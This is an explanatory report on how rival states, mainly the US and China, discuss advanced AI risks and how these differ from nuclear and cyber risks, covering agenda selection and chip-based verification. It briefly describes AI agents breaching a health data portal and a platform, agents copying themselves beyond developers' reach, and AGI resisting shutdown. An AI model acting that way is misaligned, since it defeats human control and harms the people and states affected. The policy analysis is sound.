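# How rival states discuss the risks of advanced AI, and how those risks differ from nuclear and cyber risks

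## What strategic discussion means, and the terms it uses

Strategic discussion of AI risk is talk between states, mostly rivals, about dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that could affect a state's survival or the balance of power between states. Such a danger can start with a small incident. Suppose technicians at a national health service notice an unfamiliar program working its way through a public data portal. It is an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer, and they trace its traffic to a company in a rival state. The technicians cannot tell whether a spy agency sent it or whether it strayed there during a harmless job. Officials in the rival state cannot tell either, because the company has not yet told them that anything went wrong. Each government has to decide what to say to the other, and how forcefully,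 before it knows whether anyone sent the agent there deliberately.

According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Australia has said that an agent of the American company OpenAI has already breached a government health data portal. Because Australia and the United States are allies, Australia didn't have to wonder whether the intrusion was the start of something worse, as the United States or China would if the intrusion came from the other. Paul Triolo, a China and technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is one likely reason for Washington and Beijing to notify each other under the incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026.

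### What makes a risk strategic

A risk from AI is strategic when it can affect a state's survival or its power relative to other states. Most problems with AI are not strategic and never reach a head of government. A regulator can deal with a lending model that turns down applicants from one district, and diplomats can settle a dispute over data transfers without involving their leaders. Survival and relative power are both recurring concerns in the research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Scholars in that research treat AI as a source of large strategic advantages, and they fear that it could upset power balances, intensify competition and raise the chance of war between great powers. A state will not sign up to a technical fix that leaves it weaker, and these scholars conclude that a plan for managing a strategic risk has to address what each state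 wants for its own security.

In practice, a risk's level can be judged by who has to act on it. President Trump wrote in his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that advanced AI raises national security considerations that need coordinated action across departments and agencies. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described a higher level to VOA, saying that news of an incident involving nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

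Talks are worthwhile only when one state cannot manage a risk alone. A government can set strict rules at home, but it cannot inspect a laboratory on a rival's territory, and an agent that escapes from that laboratory can cross the border.

### Terms from the Cold War

Negotiators took much of their vocabulary from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union and now apply it to AI, sometimes loosely.

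A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, a rocket that launches weather satellites can be modified to carry a warhead. AI is also dual-use, because a model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a bank's software can help a thief or an army find the same flaws.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain, as NATO tried to do when it threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons. The threat is not credible if a surprise attack can destroy the weapons behind it. Nuclear states therefore want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines provide it because an attacker cannot count on finding them all. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side has enough second-strike capability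 to destroy the other even after being struck first. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition from the 1960s onwards. It made a deliberate attack irrational, and it also made both sides nervous about any invention that might expose the submarines or disable the missiles.

Arms control is agreement between states to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or a hotline, that lowers the chance of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. VOA reported that Chris McGuire,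 a former official of the US National Security Council, has said dialogue on AI could serve the same purpose.

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, but the United States and Britain did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. In the opening case, the health service has an attribution problem, and the two governments would also have a verification problem if they later promised each other to keep their agents out of public systems.

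### Terms for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rankings change quickly, so an agreement that listed frontier models by name would be out of date within months. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Hatz adds to this definition that such models could have dangerous capabilities, so two delegations could agree to discuss "frontier AI" with different systems in mind.

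An agent is an AI system that acts on a model's answers. If asked about a flight, it can open the airline's site and pay for a ticket, while a model on its own can only describe how to book one. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. If an agent leaves its test environment and its developers shut it down a minute later, that is a malfunction. It becomes loss of control if the agent has copied itself to machines they cannot reach. A criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank has not lost control of it, because the agent is doing what he wants.

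Researchers use "superintelligence", as one word, for possible future AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The industry uses the term for systems more capable than people at every skill, as The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* points out. The US government now uses nearly the same word much more broadly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported at the end of September that the president had signed an order requiring agencies to use the term and had given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines "super intelligence" for its own purposes as whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. That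 includes software that recommends films. The difference matters because the American name for the new talks with China is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Anyone who read that name in the researchers' sense would think the two governments had agreed to discuss only systems that do not yet exist.

In late 2026, AI agents can plan and carry out complex work with little supervision, including break-ins. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. American companies lead. On an index that combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 from the US company Anthropic scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, although a recent change of method accounts for a little of the gap. Most estimates put China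 between four and ten months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in spring 2026. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a lag of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers train their models to the published tests, perhaps unintentionally. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, however, called the gap "effectively closed" because the American lead was only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with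 US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, and the November scores don't fit Stanford's conclusion well.

China is months behind the United States, and McGuire thinks it is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The lag also affects everyone else, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the performance of closed models from six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a hacking capability now found only in a guarded American system will be available to anyone in about half a year.

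### Three earlier technologies

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atoms, and a single one can destroy a city. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in 1945. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which states would hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounce nuclear weapons, followed only in 1968, when each superpower could already destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this shared vulnerability made the treaty possible. Scholars of AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, and Hatz counted 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Critics object that a bomb is a single class of weapon, while AI has uses across the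 whole economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies.

A cyber operation uses code to enter, spy on or damage someone else's computers. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts blame the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. Operations like this cost little compared with missiles and leave little evidence. An intruder who has come to read files can often destroy them too, so the victim cannot easily tell espionage from preparation for an attack. No arms control treaty covers cyber operations, but in 2015 a United Nations expert group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed on voluntary norms, including that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

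Biological weapons use germs or toxins to cause disease in people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing and stockpiling them, but its parties never created an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. Compliance is hard to check because laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. Non-state groups have also tried to use biological weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but hurt no one because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

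### Kinds of talks, and the order of preparation

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official talks (Track 1) take place between governments and are the only kind in which a state can commit itself. Officials speak cautiously in them because they are under instructions and a stray remark can be mistaken for a change of policy. Unofficial talks (Track 2) involve only outside experts, as at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Participants can try out ideas that no minister would raise, but they may find that nobody at home listens. Mixed talks (Track 1.5) bring officials and outside experts together, often with the officials attending in a private capacity, so an idea can reach a ministry without anyone having formally proposed it.

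Preparing for any of these starts with choosing which risks to discuss, because that determines who needs to attend. Talks about a danger to nuclear command need people with access to the leaders and the armed forces. Talks about laboratory accidents need engineers, and Triolo expects an incident channel to need dedicated technical staff. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic short-term goal for the US-China talks is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

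The next step is to compare each chosen risk with nuclear, cyber and biological precedents. Inspectors at a factory gate can count missiles but not copies of a program, and a delegation that has not made this comparison beforehand will spend its meetings asking for things that nobody can deliver. The choice of channel depends on both steps. Setting up a way to report incidents comes last because, as Triolo told VOA, each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on a threshold for telling each other. If an AI agent is found in a ministry's network before those rules exist, officials will still have to call their counterparts, with whatever information the company has chosen to give them.

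## Choosing which AI risks to raise

A delegation may have only one afternoon with its counterparts, which is too little time to discuss every AI risk that worries its own government. The armed forces worry about autonomous weapons, the labour ministry about jobs and the intelligence services about stolen models. The delegation needs to choose risks that its rival has its own reasons to discuss. These may not be the risks it finds most alarming, because a danger to one state may look like an opportunity to the other.

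### Five tests

No published study sets out the following five tests together. They are a synthesis of criteria that several studies use separately. A risk suits talks between rivals if:

1. the harm can cross borders;
2. it can affect a state's survival or the balance of power;
3. one state cannot manage it alone;
4. both rivals lose if it happens;
5. they can discuss it without giving away an advantage.

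Officials should first write each risk down as a specific event, such as "an AI agent from one country's company enters the other country's power grid without either government ordering it". They cannot apply the tests to a topic as broad as "AI and cyber".

Much of the support for the tests comes from past cooperation between rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why rivals have worked together on strategic technologies. One is a danger that no state can manage alone, such as international criminals using a technology. The United States and China have agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency for this reason, which supports the tests of whether a risk crosses borders and whether a state can manage it alone. Some risks can also be reduced only if both sides act. In November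 2024 the two countries agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If only one had promised this, it would have remained exposed to decisions made by the other's machines.

The test about survival and power defines a strategic risk and is based on the research that Hatz reviewed. Using this test reserves leaders' time for matters that only they can settle.

An episode from the early 1960s supports the last two tests. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries would have suffered from an accidental detonation, and Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI is harder to discuss safely. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a study of unofficial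 US-China talks, identifies two ways a conversation can do damage: it can spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or it can reveal more than a participant intended about their own side's capabilities.

When a risk fails a test, the test it fails helps show how to handle it instead. Domestic harms should go to regulators, while trade officials and standards bodies can deal with lesser cross-border harms, such as incompatible labels for AI-generated video. If one rival expects to gain from the event, the risk should be handled through bargaining or deterrence. If the only problem is that discussing the risk would reveal too much, negotiators can often narrow the topic. For example, two states can agree that both will check whether their models help people make nerve agents, without sharing their test questions.

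### What the published lists contain

The best-known list of AI risks for national security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Jim Mitre, who directs its work on global and emerging risks, presented it to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes as AI with human-level or greater intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. His five problems are:

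- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back.
- **Systemic shifts.** It might change the balance of power more slowly, as some armed forces adopt it better than others. Mitre notes that in military history adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** It might act as a "malicious mentor" and take an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
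- **Artificial entities.** It might operate beyond human control and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** The race to build it might itself start a conflict, especially if a state misjudges how close its rival is.

Mitre wrote for American defence planners, and his list mixes shared dangers with one-sided ones. Amateurs with weapons, uncontrollable systems and a war by miscalculation would hurt China as well as America. But a wonder weapon is a problem only for the rivals of the state that has it. Mitre has also stressed that progress on one problem could worsen another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a state that speeds up its own programme for fear of a rival's wonder weapon leaves its engineers less time to make sure they can control what they build.

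Scientists working for many governments categorised the risks differently. The interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and the United Nations. The 2026 edition sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. These categories describe how a harm arises, so none is specifically about one state gaining a decisive lead.

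Misuse and loss of control have the longest record in joint documents. Both were among the main categories of risk discussed at the 2023 British AI summit, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. The declaration that the United States and China signed there warns of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). A delegation that raises either risk can cite wording the other side has already accepted.

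In 2026 officials mostly named actions to take and left the dangers vague. Besides the incident channel, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September on a dialogue about what the Chinese foreign ministry called AI's "risks and benefits" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026).

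The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's foreign ministry listed keeping AI systems "under human control" among the subjects they had discussed, according to *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), from the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The American and Chinese phrases about human control sound alike, but either could refer to nuclear launch decisions, to AI agents loose on the internet or to both. Officials preparing the next round need to find out which their counterparts mean, because each subject would involve different people in the talks.

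In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in what institutions in each country had written for readers at home. They read 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages, and marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing them. They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the issue differently.

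The Chinese and American documents overlapped strongly on only two risks: that users cannot find out enough about the AI systems they deal with, and that systems do not work reliably. Overlap was weak on privacy and moderate on everything else, including bias, poor cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers help with weapons, hacking, mass persuasion and escape from human control. Within that category, the two countries differed in ways that matter for a negotiator. They came closest on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, yet a Chinese state-linked institute filed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed how much AI would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. On loss of control, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in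 the Chinese documents and far more discussion in the American ones.

Parts of the study are now out of date, as Siddiqui and colleagues partly anticipated. They collected the documents in April 2024, and much of their American evidence comes from the Biden order, which has since been rescinded. What the Chinese foreign ministry said in November 2026 suggests that Beijing now gives human control a higher priority than it did in those documents. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that agreement doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. For example, the strongest agreement they found was on transparency and reliability, which are mainly matters of product quality. They propose leaving reliability to technical standards bodies and having the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and keep those capabilities from non-state groups.

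### What rivals can discuss without giving away an advantage

That recommendation may fail the fifth test, because discussing how to test for a dangerous capability can teach the other side how to obtain it. Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to this problem. For each of four areas of technical work on AI safety, they asked whether cooperation would advance the world's most capable AI systems, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly built software.

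| Area of work | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

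Protocols, meaning agreed procedures and good practices, are the best subject for talks between rival states. The parties can write them by setting down what they already know, so neither has to teach the other anything. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and a rule about what information to share after one. The danger is mostly political, because states and companies have used standard-setting to promote rules that suit them.

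Verification is also a suitable topic to raise. Bucknall and colleagues use the word for any method of checking a claim about an AI system, including a claim made under a treaty. For example, if a developer says it trained a model on a certain set of data, a verification method should confirm or refute that claim without revealing anything else about the model. The parties can agree in advance on what they will check, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they limited surveillance flights to certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspections can still reveal more than intended, since an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also notice how its owners guard it. A rival that helps to design the checking tool could also build in a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. Many of the tools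 are at an early stage, so a delegation could propose joint research on them but could not yet base an agreement on them.

Infrastructure is harder for rival states to share, because a computing cluster bought for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous system, and connecting it to national facilities may reveal how those facilities work. Some shared software, such as Inspect, a British government framework for testing models, carries much less risk.

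Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are risky for rival states to share because testers try to draw out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A technique like that helps a tester find the worst a model could do, but it is equally useful to a developer who wants a better model. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. Tests for biased or false answers don't require such knowledge, which makes them safer to share but less interesting to heads of government.

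None of the four areas fails outright, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid the harder ones. Their ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Protocols may score well partly because they contain little that is new. The ratings are most useful for separating the safer parts of a topic from the riskier ones. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models before release would be fairly safe if it covered which dangers to test for, when to test and what result should stop a release, but much riskier if engineers swapped test questions or methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

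### Five candidates

AI systems acting outside human control pass all five tests, though not equally well. The harm has already crossed borders, as the breach of the Australian portal showed. No intrusion so far has threatened a state's survival, but Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, sees no clear way for Washington or Beijing to prove its innocence if AI agents reached the other's sensitive infrastructure. More capable systems could pose a greater danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state might win the race to superintelligence and then find the AI in charge. Neither rival gains from that, and neither can prevent it by controlling only its own laboratories. The two sides can safely discuss definitions, incident reports and emergency procedures. They need more care with techniques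 for making a model obey, because some also make it more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.

The risk that AI will give non-state groups weapons knowledge passes the first four tests easily. A germ released in one country can spread to its rival, and a group that steals a model in one country can use it in another. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years, discussed biological risks among the concerns the two countries share. The topic works only if both sides take "non-state groups" to mean groups that neither of them controls, because a government might not count it as a loss if a group it sponsored obtained a weapon. How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory is a separate question, and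 Mitre himself cautions that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. The details of tests for weapons knowledge are too sensitive to share, so the agenda should keep to which dangers both sides will test for and the protection of models against theft. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about stolen model weights in both countries' documents.

A decisive lead for one state has the highest stakes of the five risks, but it is the worst topic to raise because one side would win, or expects to. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Economic growth in the model is highest when both states cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other.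 Another RAND model, which weighs the benefits of arriving first against shared dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers, suggests that the incentives will continue to favour speed. The topic also fails the fifth test, because a state can hardly discuss how close it is to a decisive lead without revealing how advanced its programme is.

Governments have behaved accordingly. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, and China's published account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Some strategists would deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage, an idea known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Rivals can usefully discuss the fear that surrounds a lead, since a state that wrongly believes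 its rival is about to win might attack first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and advises policymakers to manage it because they cannot eliminate it. A delegation should be careful even when discussing this fear. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American team that opened with the subject might persuade it to start racing.

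Errors and escalation in the military use of AI meet the first four tests more clearly than any other risk. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a war could start that nobody wanted. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide. Secret cyberattacks may disable one side's forces without its knowledge, so both sides enter a crisis believing they can win. Neither government will explain its command systems to the other, but they can agree on principles, as they did in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and on ways to reach each other in a crisis.

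Social harms such as surveillance and job loss are poor topics for talks between rival states, although they matter a great deal to citizens and some experts include them in international lists of AI risks. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, named labour-market disruption as one of four frontier risks at a conference summarised in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*. But a government can tax, retrain workers and regulate employers without its rival's permission, and the rival might even benefit if mass unemployment weakened the country. Surveillance is a worse topic, because the state is often the one doing it and would not agree that anything had gone wrong. The parts of the problem that cross borders can be handled in other forums. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that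 works on labels showing where images and video come from, should bring in Chinese companies.

| Candidate | Crosses borders | Affects survival or power | Needs both states | Both lose | Safe to discuss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems acting outside human control | Yes | In severe cases | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Raise, starting with incidents |
| Weapons knowledge for non-state groups | Yes | In severe cases | Yes | Yes, if neither sponsors the group | In part | Raise, without test details |
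| A decisive lead for one state | Yes | Yes | In part | No | No | Discuss only the danger of misjudging it |
| Errors and escalation in military use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Raise principles and crisis contacts |
| Surveillance and job loss | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Not always | Mostly | Leave to regulators and industry bodies |

Three suitable topics are still a lot for a new dialogue. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with the most tractable areas, perhaps with a working group on one or two of them. Agent incidents and military errors are further along because the leaders agreed in September to work on channels for both. Talks on weapons knowledge need more preparation because each government must first decide what its experts may say.

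### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Some researchers think discussions of advanced AI's risks exaggerate the danger. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread just as gradually, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of it with familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may do. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because a salesman and a fraudster may ask for the same email. They think defences work better at later stages, such as when a filter catches the fraudulent email. They want governments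 to invest in this kind of resilience, and warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create points of failure.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, two leaders who spend an afternoon discussing superintelligence are wasting their time, and might come away with an excuse for controls that do more harm than good. Rendall and colleagues cite other sceptics whose arguments support parts of this case. One argument is that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Another, from the political scientist James Fearon, is that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay is not an argument against talks on military errors.

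The events of 2026 weaken the objection. One company's agents, OpenAI's, were enough to breach a foreign government's portal, whether or not hospitals and factories had reorganised around AI. Slow adoption therefore protects less against this danger than against job losses. The incidents do not show that AI will escape control permanently or threaten a state's survival, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call them security failures of the kind that tighter permissions are meant to prevent. Even then, a government would want to know quickly when a rival's company has had such a failure.

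Sceptics and pessimists can therefore support the same agenda item if officials word it carefully. Trump, for example, agreed to the incident channel while remaining reluctant to add new guardrails. An item called "risks of superintelligence" invites an argument about whether superintelligence will ever exist, while one about AI agents from one country found in the other's hospital network raises questions that officials can settle. The investor Stephen Wu raised one such question with AFP, asking whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

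## What carries over from nuclear arms control, and what does not

Rivals can discuss a risk without trusting each other, but neither will accept a limit unless it can check that the other is keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union could check limits on missiles because missiles are large, few in number and owned only by governments. AI models have none of these features. The chips used to train them are more like missiles because they are physical, scarce and hard to make, so most proposals for checking an AI agreement focus on chips.

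### Eight properties compared

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors see and count it? | Missiles and silos, yes | Large data centres, yes; models, no | Limits have to apply to chips and data centres |
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | A register can work for both, but chips are harder to detect |
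| Owner | Governments | Mostly companies | Governments must first bind their own companies |
| Civilian value | Mainly power stations, which don't need bomb-grade material | The whole economy | Bans cost more, and inspectors see more trade secrets |
| Speed of spread | Four years from the first American test to the first Soviet one | About four months from closed to open-weight models | Terms may be out of date before anyone signs them |
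| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the file can copy it | Controls must work before a model leaks |
| Dangerous threshold | A nuclear explosion | No single event | Negotiators need a stand-in, such as the size of a training run |
| Makers' understanding | Physicists can explain how a bomb works | Developers cannot fully explain what a model does | Test results settle less than a radiation reading does |

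Satellites can photograph missile silos, which do not move. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between silos and biological laboratories, whose equipment has both peaceful and military uses. An inspector in a data centre could count the chips, read the power meters and trace the cables, but could not tell by looking whether the chips were training a chatbot, screening drugs or planning an air campaign. Nor would the inspection account for the finished model, because it is a file that someone could already have copied to another country.

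Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed quantity to look for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This threshold helps inspectors judge how serious a loss is. Chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, as Hatz notes. Unlike the uranium in a bomb, they can also be reused. A chip that has finished one training run can start another the same day, so a count of chips is of little use unless inspectors also know how many hours they ran.

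If a training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish it in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draw about 130 megawatts. A state that cheated would therefore have to hide a small city's worth of power use for nearly five months. With only 10,000 chips, the run would take about four years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

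A stricter limit is much harder to police. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four draft agreements that would ban training runs above a set size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table below combines the paper's estimates of what a facility looks like from outside with the time it would need for a run of each size, assuming that smaller clusters work as efficiently as larger ones.

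| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A very large site with its own cooling plant | 145 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 4 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 40 years | 29 days |
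| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 400 years | 290 days |

If an agreement capped training at 10²⁴ operations, a data centre that could pass for a hotel could exceed the cap in a month. Engineers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the cap would have to fall over time to cover the same danger. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities with 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide them. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single project, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but concealment would make detection harder.

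Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own all that exist. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A government that signs an AI agreement is therefore mostly making promises about what companies will do, and it needs domestic laws to keep those promises. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can regulate them.

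Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep civilian power separate from weapons. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, where the same model can serve both purposes. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, since France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations and the same process yields plutonium for bombs. Still, an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but has no comparable way to measure how suited an AI model is to military use.

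The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the American programme. In 2026, according to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry before it could use what its spies had learned, whereas anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model on the day of its release. The United States and Russia needed about a year to negotiate New START, their last treaty on nuclear arsenals. At the pace of 2026, open-weight models would match a closed model's abilities long before such talks ended.

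Because models can be copied, they also can't be taken back the way a weapon can. A stolen bomb is missing from storage, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice the theft. Anyone with the file can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, which Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and cheap. Inspectors could count every chip in a country and still miss a stolen model, though whoever has it will need chips to run it on a large scale.

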